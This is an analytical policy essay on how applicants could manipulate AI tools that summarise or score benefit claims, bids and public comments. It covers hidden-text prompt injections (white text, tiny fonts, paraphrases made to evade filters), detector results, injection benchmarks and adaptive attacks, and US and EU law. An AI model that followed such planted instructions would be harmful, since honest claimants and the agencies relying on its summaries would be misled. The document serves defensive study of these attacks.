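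High turnover makes it harder to learn from experience. Electronic Immigration Network reports that UK inspectors found asylum decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42.2% a year, typically after about 11 months in the role. Under the assumptions above, someone who left after 11 months would have about a 50% chance of never having caught a corrupted output.

Ordinary errors are much more common than attacks, and they give officials a better reason to check. In the municipal experiment, the assistant got something wrong in 19.5% of honest files. At that rate, 9,900 honest files would produce about 1,900 faulty outputs, or 120 for every output corrupted by an attack. Officials will find it easier to keep checking if they find a mistake in every fifth file than if they find an attack every year or so. But an official who finds a false income will probably assume the software made a mistake,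 correct it and never ask whether the applicant planted it.

### Four ways to organise the review

Agencies can design reviews that depend less on reviewers being constantly suspicious. The illustrative times below use the 72 and 49 minutes implied by the Home Office pilot, plus an assumed three minutes to compare the main values in a summary with the official record.

| Review design | Staff time for 10,000 files | Evidence |
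|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI output | 3,800 hours, the time the summaries would have saved | Reduced overreliance in an online experiment |
| Read a 2% sample in full | 240 hours | Found a high rate of faulty Home Office summaries |
| Check key values in every file | 500 hours | Proposed for the municipal assistant, but not tested there |
| Plant 100 test files | 80 hours, plus the time to write them | Indirect, from visual search experiments |

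Deciding before opening the AI summary protects officials against a false one because they have already read the file. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with online participants answering questions about nutrition. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing its answer and an explanation, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest. Officials should also write down the key facts before opening the summary, in case it alters what they remember. This approach loses most of the time a summary would save, so it makes most sense for cases with high stakes or close to a threshold.

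Reading a random sample of files in full measures common errors well but is a poor way to find rare attacks. If 16 of 10,000 files have corrupted outputs, a sample of 200 has a 28% chance of including at least one. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 1,700 files and 2,000 hours of review. Rather than enlarge the random sample that much, an agency would do better to also review files in which the AI's version of a fact changes the outcome, because an applicant who plants a false value has little reason to choose one that doesn't affect the outcome.

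Checking key values against official records covers every file, but only the facts those records contain. It also requires summaries that give the source of each value. The Home Office left source references out of its pilot to keep the tool simple, and some officials said this limited the time they saved.

Planting test files is the only one of the four designs that measures the catch rate directly. Managers insert invented cases with a known error, record whether officials notice, and remove the cases before anyone is paid. If officials catch 50 of 100, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 40% and 60%. The tests can also help keep officials alert. A follow-up study by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep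 finding rare targets afterwards. The test set should include unusual but honest files, because otherwise an official could get a perfect score by flagging everything strange.

Planted files also help to interpret warning signs that are easier to collect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends auditing how often officials agree with AI recommendations and whether they approve them too quickly to have checked them. High agreement may just mean that the AI is usually right, but an official who also approves the planted errors is not checking enough. For the most serious decisions, the paper suggests requiring written reasons instead of a simple approval. This would help more if officials had to cite the page of the file that supports each key fact, since they could otherwise write convincing reasons from a false summary.

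An agency could also show the summary to the people it concerns, which would catch many errors that hurt honest claimants. Asylum claimants in the UK are not told when AI summarises their case, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, although they are the most likely to notice that an important fact is missing. A claimant would not report a false fact she had planted for her own benefit, so to catch those, someone with opposing interests, such as the employer in an unemployment claim, would need to read the summary too.

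## Technical defences and their cost to honest applicants

Officials will miss some manipulated files, so agencies also need software that keeps manipulations away from the model or limits the damage. Such software can compare the visible page with the text extracted from it, screen that text for instructions, mark it as untrusted before the model receives it, restrict what the model can output or do, and then check the output against official records. Each defence works against only some manipulations, and most can also harm honest applicants.

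### Comparing the page with the extracted text

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that looks for words that software extracts from a document but readers cannot see on the page. The tool splits the document into blocks and searches each one for wording similar to ten phrases typical of injections. If a block looks suspicious, the tool runs OCR on an image of that part of the page and lists any extracted words that the OCR did not find. It raises an alarm only if the suspicious words are among them, so an article that quotes an injection in ordinary print passes.

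Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents. It found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents Murray made for the test, which used white text, tiny fonts, text outside the page and other methods. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, a rate of 0.09%. Two occurred because the OCR misread non-English letters, and the third because of very small print. The other 119 were real documents, mostly CVs and preprints, that contained instructions to an AI. The tool flagged all 113 with hidden instructions and passed the six with visible ones.

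The detection rate is weak evidence that the tool would catch differently worded instructions, because Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases much like those the tool looks for. The ICML papers do not settle the question, since Murray did not check the ones that raised no alarm. The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed them, or the tool may have missed them.

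PhantomLint also ignores hidden text that does not resemble an instruction, and over 90% of the cases in the résumé study were of this kind. Zhang and colleagues' detectors look for any hidden text, so they catch more manipulation but also flag more innocent files. Of 100 résumés that only their main detector flagged, 40 were false alarms, often caused by decorative text in the background colour, watermark fragments or unusual headers.

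### Screening for instructions

A second kind of filter searches the extracted text for sentences addressed to an AI system, whether visible or hidden. ResumeShield combines this search with checks for hidden text. Barach tested it on 104 invented résumés, of which 72 contained an instruction and 32 were clean. Half of the instructions used well-known wording, and half were paraphrases designed to evade the filter. ResumeShield detected all 36 instructions with well-known wording and 32 of the 36 paraphrases, or 94.4% overall.

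The tool raised no false alarms on 32 clean résumés, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. The documents averaged only 462 characters, and the tool cannot yet read PDFs, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle a long medical file.

All four missed instructions were visible paraphrases. Barach argues that this puts applicants in a dilemma, because the software detects hidden instructions and a human reader can spot visible ones. The argument is persuasive for a two-page résumé, but much less so for a medical file too long for anyone to read in full.

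A filter can also detect an instruction but fail to remove it. When Barach relied on the filters alone to clean the text, 12 of the 72 instructions still worked on a simulated model. The detector had missed only four, so at least eight flagged résumés would still have changed the result. An agency should therefore have a person look at a flagged file before a cleaned version goes to the model.

General-purpose filters did much worse on real documents. Zhang and colleagues ran three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One found 87 of these but also flagged more than 9,000 clean résumés. The other two wrongly flagged only five or six each, but found only seven and five of the 100. Developers had designed these two to find explicit commands, which few of the résumés contained. The comparison also favours the researchers' own two detectors, because they chose the 100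 from cases that both detectors had found.

### When half the alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when few documents contain anything to find. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 documents and 1% contain hidden instructions. A detector that finds 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces

1,000 × 0.95 = 950 true alarms and 99,000 × 0.01 = 990 false alarms.

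The detector classifies 99% of documents correctly, yet slightly more than half of those it flags contain no hidden instructions. If the agency rejected every flagged document, it would turn away 990 honest submissions and still let through 50 with hidden instructions.

The proportions change with both rates. In the résumé study, about 0.07% of files contained an explicit command. The table shows the proportions at that rate, and with a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, close to PhantomLint's result on academic papers.

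| Documents with hidden instructions | Clean documents wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 950 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.07% | 1% | 67 | 999 | 6% |
| 0.07% | 0.1% | 67 | 100 | 40% |

An agency may not achieve PhantomLint's low false-alarm rate, because academic papers are much more uniform than the mix of forms, letters and scans in a benefit file.

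False alarms also fall more heavily on some applicants. A free template may contain leftover text that its user has never seen. Screen readers, which read documents aloud for blind people, use image descriptions that are not visible on the page. Howard (2026) notes in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* that a PDF's text layer helps make documents available to such technology. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of recognised text to make the file searchable, and a crude rule against invisible text would flag every such scan. Comparing that layer with the page would clear a good scan, but smudges and handwriting could still cause mismatches.

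Suppose half of the 990 false alarms fall on the 5% of honest submissions made with one of these tools. One in ten of those submissions would raise a false alarm, compared with about one in 190 of the others. The same people would probably be wrongly flagged again the next time they applied, because they would still be using the same software.

A flag should therefore lead to an inquiry rather than a rejection. Barach likewise recommends sending flagged résumés to a person with the evidence attached. Checking all 1,940 flagged documents at five minutes each would take about 160 hours. The official could see the hidden words beside the page, dismiss obvious leftovers and ask the applicant about the rest. Meanwhile, the agency could keep assessing the visible content.

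Even when a detector correctly flags a hidden instruction, it does not show why the instruction was put there. Murray found one paper whose hidden instruction was meant only to reveal whether a reviewer had used AI. An applicant may also not know that an adviser added hidden text to a document.

### Marking and separating untrusted text

The agency can enclose text that passes the filters in markers that label it as data. In Barach's tests, this stopped all 72 instructions even with the filters turned off, but only because he had programmed the simulated model to ignore instructions inside the markers. He acknowledges that a real model would not always obey the markers. In the municipal experiment, which used real models, a similar defence reduced successful attacks by only about a third.

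Developers can train a model to respect the separation more reliably, but an agency that rents access to a commercial model usually cannot. Even perfect separation would not keep hidden facts from affecting the result. Howard asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for worked answers to an algebra quiz with five visible problems. The PDF also contained hidden commands and a sixth problem, also hidden. Both assistants ignored the commands but solved the extra problem, and both noted that it was not on the printed page. Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant, so the test does not establish how often this happens. A bidder's hidden list of past contracts could enter an assessment in the same way.

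### How far newer models resist injection

The strongest models now resist injection much better than their predecessors. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a benchmark of planted instructions meant to make AI agents take harmful actions, such as stealing data or transferring money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once. For most other companies' leading models, the chance with 15 attempts was 24% to 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a similar set of attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

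An agency cannot assume that a newer or more capable model is safer against prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a decline in how well Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards block injections. By contrast, Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

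Cheaper models can be much weaker against prompt injection. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, but 41.9% succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 8.4% of the injections, yet its score on its assigned task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when injections were present. In a disputed unemployment claim, an employer's injection could therefore spoil the summary of the worker's account even if the model did not follow it.

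These tests mostly measure whether an agent takes a harmful action, not whether it grades a document fairly. A model that refuses to send money to a stranger might still give a bid a slightly higher score than it deserves. An agency would have to test for this kind of bias on its own task.

### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Most tests use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can change an attack that fails. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences that had done well in their original tests, and none withstood attackers who adapted to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that let few fixed attacks succeed could let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, since the researchers ran the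 adaptive attacks on 40 vulnerable cases and the fixed ones on 420.

A low attack success rate may also reflect the model rather than the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its fixed attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so any defence tested on that model would look excellent. Even a failed adaptive attack may not show that a defence works, because the attacker may have been weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an adaptive attack, but the attacking software never got enough feedback to improve, so the paper claims protection only against fixed attacks.

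Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against a stronger automated attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts, or 13% with an extra safeguard. Without the safeguard, every success came from a request that a safety filter had passed to an older model, which suggests that an agency should test the whole system, not only its main model. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, far more than someone filing a single claim would get. A consultant who files many claims could come closer.

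### Restricting what the model can output or do

An agency can also limit the harm done when a model follows an injected instruction. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models secrets to protect and used an adaptive attacker to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each response before sending it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can check for a secret it already has, but it can't tell an undeserved score of 8 from a deserved one.

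The most useful restrictions on a document-processing assistant limit its actions. If the assistant cannot change bank details or archive a file, an injection cannot make it do either. The assistant could still suggest a false account number, so the payment system should take the number from the official form. Limiting the assistant's answers to "met", "not met" and "unclear" would keep stray instructions out of its output, but an injection could still make it answer "met" for an ineligible applicant.

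Strict limits can hurt applicants whose circumstances do not fit the permitted answers. A carer with irregular income from three sources may need more explanation than a single field can hold. An answer of "unclear" should therefore send the file to a person rather than count against the applicant. *AutoDojo* also found that defences that restrict the system around a model can make it less useful.

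### Checking the output against official records

The last defence compares the model's answer with information the applicant did not supply. In the housing example, a tax record would expose the false income in the summary, whether it came from a hidden command, a misleading attachment or an ordinary model error. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that the defences that last tend to use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as where information came from. A tax authority's database is harder for an applicant to alter than the wording of a letter.

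Checking applications against official records works only for recorded facts, and records can be out of date. A worker who lost her job in March may truthfully report €22,500 while last year's tax record still says €31,000. If the software automatically replaced her figure with the official one, she would lose an allowance she was entitled to. The agency should instead show both figures with their dates and ask her for recent payslips.

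### Why filters miss lies and arguments

The table shows which manipulations each defence can address. "Partly" means that the defence reduces successful attempts but does not prevent them all.

| Manipulation | Compare page and text | Screen for instructions | Separate untrusted text | Restrict outputs and actions | Check official records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | Yes, if the comparison works | Partly | Partly | Limits the harm | If it changes a recorded fact |
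| Visible command | No | Partly | Partly | Limits the harm | If it changes a recorded fact |
| Hidden false qualification | Yes, if the tool looks for all hidden text | No | No | No | If a record exists |
| Visible false fact | No | No | No | No | If a record exists |
| Persuasive framing | No | No | No | No | No |

A better filter for commands would not change the last two rows. Suppose two applicants submit identical letters stating an income of €22,500, and only one is telling the truth. Any filter that examines only the letter has to treat both the same, so it will either stop the honest applicant or let the liar through. To tell them apart, the agency needs evidence from outside the letter, such as a payslip or a tax record.

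Persuasive arguments are even harder to defend against, because every fact in them may be true. A worker with a weak case for quitting over unsafe staffing can use much the same words as one with a strong case, and officials have no record they can check to see how much weight the explanation deserves.

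## What the law requires of an agency that uses AI

When filters and reviewers both miss a manipulated reading, it becomes part of an official decision, which the people affected may be able to challenge. Most of the legal duties they can rely on predate LLMs and apply whether a person or a machine made the mistake. But these duties expose manipulation only if someone has a reason to object and can get the documents, and often only the person who gained from the manipulation knows about it.

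### Comments that agencies have to answer

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency must therefore give reasons that fit the evidence and respond to significant comments, which are roughly those that could justify changing the rule. A single proposal may attract thousands of comments, as Ascher notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*.

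Failing to address one point can be enough for a court to block an agency's decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because they expected many people to detach the belts. The Supreme Court ruled against them partly because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned a federal plan to limit ozone pollution from 23 states. Commenters had asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and lower-court rulings later removed 12 states from the plan, at least temporarily. The Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer the question properly. The dissenters doubted that anyone had raised the question clearly enough.

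An AI tool could easily miss a point like that by filing it under a broad theme such as "state participation", and the agency could not excuse the omission by blaming the software. A commenter whose argument is overlooked among the comments from a mass campaign can therefore sue, if it can afford to. The remedy is limited because a court usually sends the rule back to the agency, which can answer the comment and adopt the same rule again.

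A firm that wants to block a rule could also exploit the agency's duty to respond. It could bury a serious objection in a 900-page filing, hope that the agency's tool misses it, and then sue the agency for not responding. This tactic is possible but undocumented, and a court may refuse to consider an objection that the firm raised too obscurely.

Agencies can test for omissions before they publish a rule. Ascher suggests comparing the AI summary with a sample of comments that staff independently consider significant. With a sample of 50, staff are almost certain to find at least one omission if the summary leaves out 10% of significant comments, but they have only a 39% chance if it leaves out 1%. Even if they find none, the true omission rate could be as high as about 6%, or 60 unanswered comments in a docket with 1,000 significant ones.

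The requirement to give reasons is less useful against false evidence. A court can see when an agency's cost estimate contradicts the record, but if a trade association supplied the only figures and inflated them, the agency's explanation will match the record. Courts generally do not commission new studies to check the evidence.

According to Lee, former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, and a computer scientist at the University of Florida adds that nobody can generally explain how these systems reach their conclusions. That may matter less than it appears, because courts mostly consider whether the agency's published reasons are sound, and nobody can directly observe how an official reaches a conclusion either. An agency that used AI to sort comments, then read and answered the important ones, should be able to defend its rule. Defending the rule would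 be harder if the agency cited the AI's tally as evidence of public opinion.

In that second case the agency might have to explain the tool itself. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry points out that agencies already have to disclose the technical data and computer models behind a rule. According to an analysis she quotes, they may also have to explain how developers designed an AI product and how staff prompted it and checked its answers. Public Citizen opposes all use of AI in rulemaking, so it has a reason to read the disclosure duty broadly, but the comparison with computer models is sensible.

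### Notice and a hearing for benefit claimants

The US Constitution requires due process before the government takes away a benefit that someone is legally entitled to. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
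- what the safeguard would cost the government.

The Court decided that the agency could stop Eldridge's payments before giving him a full hearing. It relied partly on the fact that the agency had already told him its tentative conclusion, summarised the evidence and let him respond in writing. It also considered doctors' reports more reliable than the testimony used to decide whether someone is poor enough for welfare. That second reason is weaker if AI scribes add findings that no doctor made to the notes doctors sign.

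This kind of notice can help a claimant see that her case was misread. Suppose an employer's reply to an unemployment claim contains a hidden instruction, and the AI summary leaves out the worker's complaints about safety. If the notice says she gave no good reason for leaving, she will know that something is wrong. She needn't prove that anyone planted an instruction, or even that the agency used AI, because an appeal judge can read her complaints. If the notice said only that she "does not meet the requirements", she wouldn't know why she was denied.

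The *Mathews* test also gives claimants an argument for seeing the source of each important fact. If the software already links facts to documents, adding those links to the notice would be little burden and could prevent many mistakes. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho found that a statistical tool the state used to set care budgets for disabled adults violated due process, partly because the state had built it on unreliable data. The court's reasoning would also apply to an AI system that regularly lost evidence, although the case involved neither an LLM nor gaming.

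The Supreme Court has not settled whether the Constitution gives first-time applicants for a benefit the same protection as people already receiving one. Laws on social security and unemployment insurance give these applicants a right to appeal anyway.

### Wrongful grants that nobody appeals

None of these rights helps to correct a decision to grant someone a housing allowance based on a false income. The applicant won't appeal a decision in her favor, other applicants don't see her file, and in US federal courts a taxpayer generally can't sue just because the government paid the wrong person. Unemployment insurance is an exception because employers can appeal, and they often have a financial reason to, since states usually raise an employer's tax rate when its former workers receive benefits.

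This imbalance also distorts what an agency learns. Suppose an AI system contributes to 100 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful grants. If 40 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 30 win, the agency learns of 30 wrongful refusals. If it also audits a random 2% of grants, it finds about two wrongful ones. The agency would seem far too strict, although it made equal numbers of both mistakes, and it might respond by making the system more lenient.

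An agency therefore has to challenge its own decisions. By law, the Social Security Administration checks at least half of the disability insurance claims that state examiners grant, usually before payments begin. It can also reopen a decision at any time if it finds fraud. But these checks also need outside evidence to expose a false document.

### The White Sands contract

Losing bidders have an obvious reason to challenge procurement decisions, and one has now taken a dispute over AI to court. TRAX International, a Las Vegas company, competed to provide support services at the White Sands Missile Range, an Army test site in New Mexico. It lost to Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract. *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Army rated the two companies.

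| | Trax | Southwest Range Services |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding, with 1 significant strength and 2 strengths | Outstanding, with 2 significant strengths and 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good, with 2 strengths and 1 weakness | Outstanding, with 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
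| Evaluated cost | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

The Army paid $29.4 million more for the proposal it considered better. It found one weakness in Trax's proposal, which was that Trax supposedly planned to reorganise the existing workforce by mirroring the range's own structure. Trax objected that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and not as a plan for the workforce. The Army conceded that it had been wrong to assign this weakness.

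GAO nevertheless denied the protest on 14 May 2026 because it concluded that the error had made no difference. A protester has to show prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. The official who chose the winner had listed the weakness but had not mentioned it when explaining why Southwest's proposal was better. That explanation relied on Southwest's strengths, and continuity of operations counted for much less than staffing.

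The decision does not mention AI. Trax made that allegation in a lawsuit filed in late July at the US Court of Federal Claims, which also hears disputes over contract awards. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, Trax calls the weakness "a classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked. The Army has said the official who made the final choice did not use AI. Trax says the Army refused to say whether the board did, and that the official simply adopted the board's findings. Trax wants the Army to evaluate the proposals again and make a new decision.

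The public evidence so far does not establish that AI invented the weakness. An evaluator skimming two long proposals could have made the same mistake, especially since the word "mirroring" did appear in Trax's proposal. The source of the error may not matter much to the result, because the Army has already admitted the error, and proof that AI caused it would not make it more important to the award.

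The allegation could matter more for Southwest's strengths. If an AI tool also produced those and nobody checked them, the reasons GAO relied on would be weaker. However, GAO compared several of the strengths with the proposals and found support, which can make a strength reasonable even if an AI tool suggested it. Trax argued, for instance, that the Army had credited Southwest with offering to keep 100% of the current staff when it had offered to keep only 97%. GAO found that 97% was the rate Southwest had achieved at the start of its previous contract, while its new proposal gave priority to keeping everyone.

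The case was still pending in August 2026, when Washington Technology published *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, and the Army declined to comment. Lawyers who spoke to Federal News Network expected Trax to have a hard time winning, but thought the case could force the Army to reveal how it used AI unless the court dismisses it first.

### What a losing bidder has to prove

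An earlier protester had less success. After losing an order for cloud services for the government's background-check system, Salient CRGT suggested that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient did not respond to that statement, so in *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026) GAO dismissed the AI allegations as abandoned. It denied the rest of the protest. Salient had bid about $78 million more than the winner, and GAO found that even top technical ratings would not have given it a substantial chance of winning. Burr & Forman suggest that Salient dropped the AI argument because it lacked the information to support it.

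Neither Trax nor Salient accuses a rival of manipulating an AI tool. A bidder making that accusation would have more to prove than either company. It would have to show that the manipulative text existed, that a tool read it, that it changed the tool's output, that officials relied on that output, and that the change could have affected the award.

The first of these steps may be easier than it sounds. In many protests, the losing bidder's lawyers can see the winner's proposal if they promise to keep it from their client, which is how Trax's lawyers could quote Southwest's figure of 97%. Lawyers with this access could also search the proposal for hidden text if the agency hands over the original file rather than a printout. The later steps depend on records that agencies may not keep, such as the unsaved reports from Special Operations Command's tool.

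Even with full records, GAO and the court defer to an agency's judgement. They ask whether an evaluation was reasonable, not whether it was right. If hidden text caused a model to call an ordinary training plan a strength, and an official wrote a plausible explanation, the rating would probably survive. But an agency must treat equal proposals equally, so a competing bidder could expose the rating and win a protest by showing that it offered something nearly identical and received no credit. Trax made this argument in its protest, and GAO rejected it because the two companies' management charts differed.

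Poor documentation gives protesters a better chance of winning. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* describes a 2026 win by Amentum Technology against the Defense Intelligence Agency, on grounds unrelated to AI. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest over AI will probably also succeed because of poor documentation. Ira Rushing of the law firm Tully Rinckey told Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's work. That overstates the burden, since the challenger normally has to show that an award was unreasonable. But an agency with no record of review will struggle to rebut such a claim.

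If an agency doesn't disclose whether it used AI, bidders may look for signs of it in the evaluation. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) recommends watching for repetitive phrases, vague conclusions and descriptions that don't match the proposal. Officials wrote repetitive and vague evaluations long before LLMs, so the first two signs are poor evidence of AI use. A false description is much more useful to a bidder because it is a ground for protest whether a person or an AI wrote it.

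### The White House rules and the disclosure gap

OMB, the White House budget office, issued a memo in April 2025 that requires agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing a system before use, assessing its effects, monitoring it, training its operators and giving affected people a way to appeal. Monitoring could reveal that a system is vulnerable, but ordinary testing might not. The municipal assistant's accuracy on honest files, for example, did not measure how it would respond to a planted command. For an agency worried about gaming, adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, is more important. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating AI in the US Government* notes that the Biden administration's earlier memo called for such testing.

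The practices apply only if an agency classifies its tool as high-impact, which civilian agencies have rarely done for tools related to procurement. The definition requires the AI's output to be a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can argue that a tool that writes summaries doesn't qualify because it merely helps the official who decides. But a false claim in a summary influences the decision because the official relies on it.

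Timm wants agencies to apply the label to generative AI that evaluates bids, test those tools and train the people who use them. In an email quoted by Washington Technology, he argues that agencies that don't label their tools have either skipped the minimum practices or failed to disclose them. Some of these tools may not affect awards, but the main problem with the missing labels is that outsiders can't tell. The memo is an instruction to agencies, so a bidder may not be able to win a challenge just by showing that an agency ignored it.

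A federal law from 2022 requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but an inventory doesn't show whether an agency used AI on a particular bid. Alan Chvotkin, a procurement lawyer, told Federal News Network that he would like solicitations to state whether and where an agency will use AI, and how people will check its recommendations. He distinguishes compliance checks from evaluation. The difference matters to bidders because a false report of a missing form is easy to correct, while a made-up weakness may influence the whole comparison of bids.

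### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A national law can allow such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, such as a chance to contest the result before a person. The rule may still apply when an official merely approves whatever the software proposes. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied on it heavily. By the same logic, Article 22 could cover an AI assistant that proposes who is eligible for aid, although the argument is weaker for an ordinary case summary, which is less like a score.

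Article 22 protects the person whose data the agency processes. A claimant wrongly refused aid can use it, as they could an appeal, but nobody can use either to challenge aid wrongly granted to someone else. Article 22 does not protect companies, so most bidders cannot use it.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with manipulation. It classifies AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires that such systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and are made aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness, including resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's output by exploiting its weaknesses. A hidden command fits that description well, but a false income in an attachment does not, since the model is working normally on bad information. An agency could still have to address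 the resulting errors under the duty of accuracy.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for benefits and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, agencies have to rely on older law and their own policies.

The Act will also leave gaps. Of the three schemes in the municipal experiment, it probably covers the housing allowance and the emergency aid, but not the digitalisation grant for businesses. Its list of high-risk uses does not include evaluating bids or sorting comments on rules. An agency may also be able to exempt a system that only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. If agencies classify summaries as preparatory, they could exempt the tools through which false facts reach an official.

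Italy has gone further in procurement. In 2019 its highest administrative court, the Council of State, held that people affected by an algorithm that had assigned teachers to schools must be able to find out how it worked. Article 30 of the 2023 Public Contracts Code turned that principle into rules for automated procurement. Bidders have a right to know when a decision about them involves an automated process and to receive meaningful information about its logic. A person must be able to check, confirm or reject the result. Contracting authorities must obtain the source code and documentation, take steps to correct errors and publish a list of the systems they use.

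If Article 30 had applied to the White Sands award, Trax would have had a strong claim to an answer about the evaluation board. That answer might still have left out an evaluator who pasted a proposal into a chatbot without telling anyone, because an authority can't disclose what it doesn't know. An explanation of a system's general logic also wouldn't reveal that one bid contained a hidden command, because someone has to look at the file to find that.

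### What belongs in the record

Courts usually judge an agency's decision on the administrative record, which contains the documents and reasons the agency relied on. Courts have not settled how much of an AI system's work belongs in that record. Agencies can argue that prompts and draft summaries resemble an official's private notes, and some US appeals courts have held that internal deliberations do not belong in the record. GAO has also long allowed agencies to discard evaluators' worksheets if the remaining documents explain the contract award. But an official who reads a summary instead of the submission has relied on the summary, so it is much more like evidence than a private note.

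Keeping the material also lets an auditor find out whether a manipulation worked. An auditor who discovers hidden text in a bid, and who has the original file, the prompt and the same version of the model, can run the evaluation 20 times with the text and 20 times without it. If a particular strength appears in the output of 18 runs with the text and only four without it, the text almost certainly made the difference. One run of each would prove little because, as Ascher points out, an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. The auditor cannot run this test if the agency kept only the extracted text or if the vendor has withdrawn the model.

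An agency should therefore save at least the original submission, the exact prompt, the name and version of the model, the output and any changes an official made. The output matters most because it shows what the official saw, even when nobody can run the model again. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months, a minimum that is too short when a false claim could secure a benefit for years.

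Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. PubKGroup objects to using this account as the explanation for an award, because it does not necessarily relate to the final output. US procurement rules require the choice of a winner to reflect an official's independent judgement, so the official has to write the reasons. The model's account may still help an investigator, for instance if it mentions an instruction that appears nowhere on the printed page.

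### Whether disclosure helps gaming

If an agency discloses its prompt, a bidder can tailor the next proposal to the model. Agencies can reduce this risk by separating what they disclose before a decision from what they disclose afterwards. A notice that AI will check proposals for compliance reveals little that bidders could exploit. National Law Review already advises contractors to assume that software may summarise their proposals, and to use clear headings and precise terms.

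After the award, the agency can give its prompt to the court and to lawyers who promise to keep it confidential, as happens with bids now. Disclosure is riskier if the agency uses the same prompt for years, because a consultant who learns it in one case could use it in many others. The agency can reduce this risk by changing the prompt between competitions, though it would have to test each new version.

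In procurement, much of the prompt should contain no secrets. An agency may not judge bids by criteria it has not announced, and violations are among the more common grounds for a successful protest. If the prompt limits relevant experience to contracts with national ministries and the solicitation doesn't, the instruction could be unlawful. A bidder gains little by reading a prompt that only repeats the published criteria. Only the checks for hidden text and fraud are worth protecting, and a court can examine those in private.

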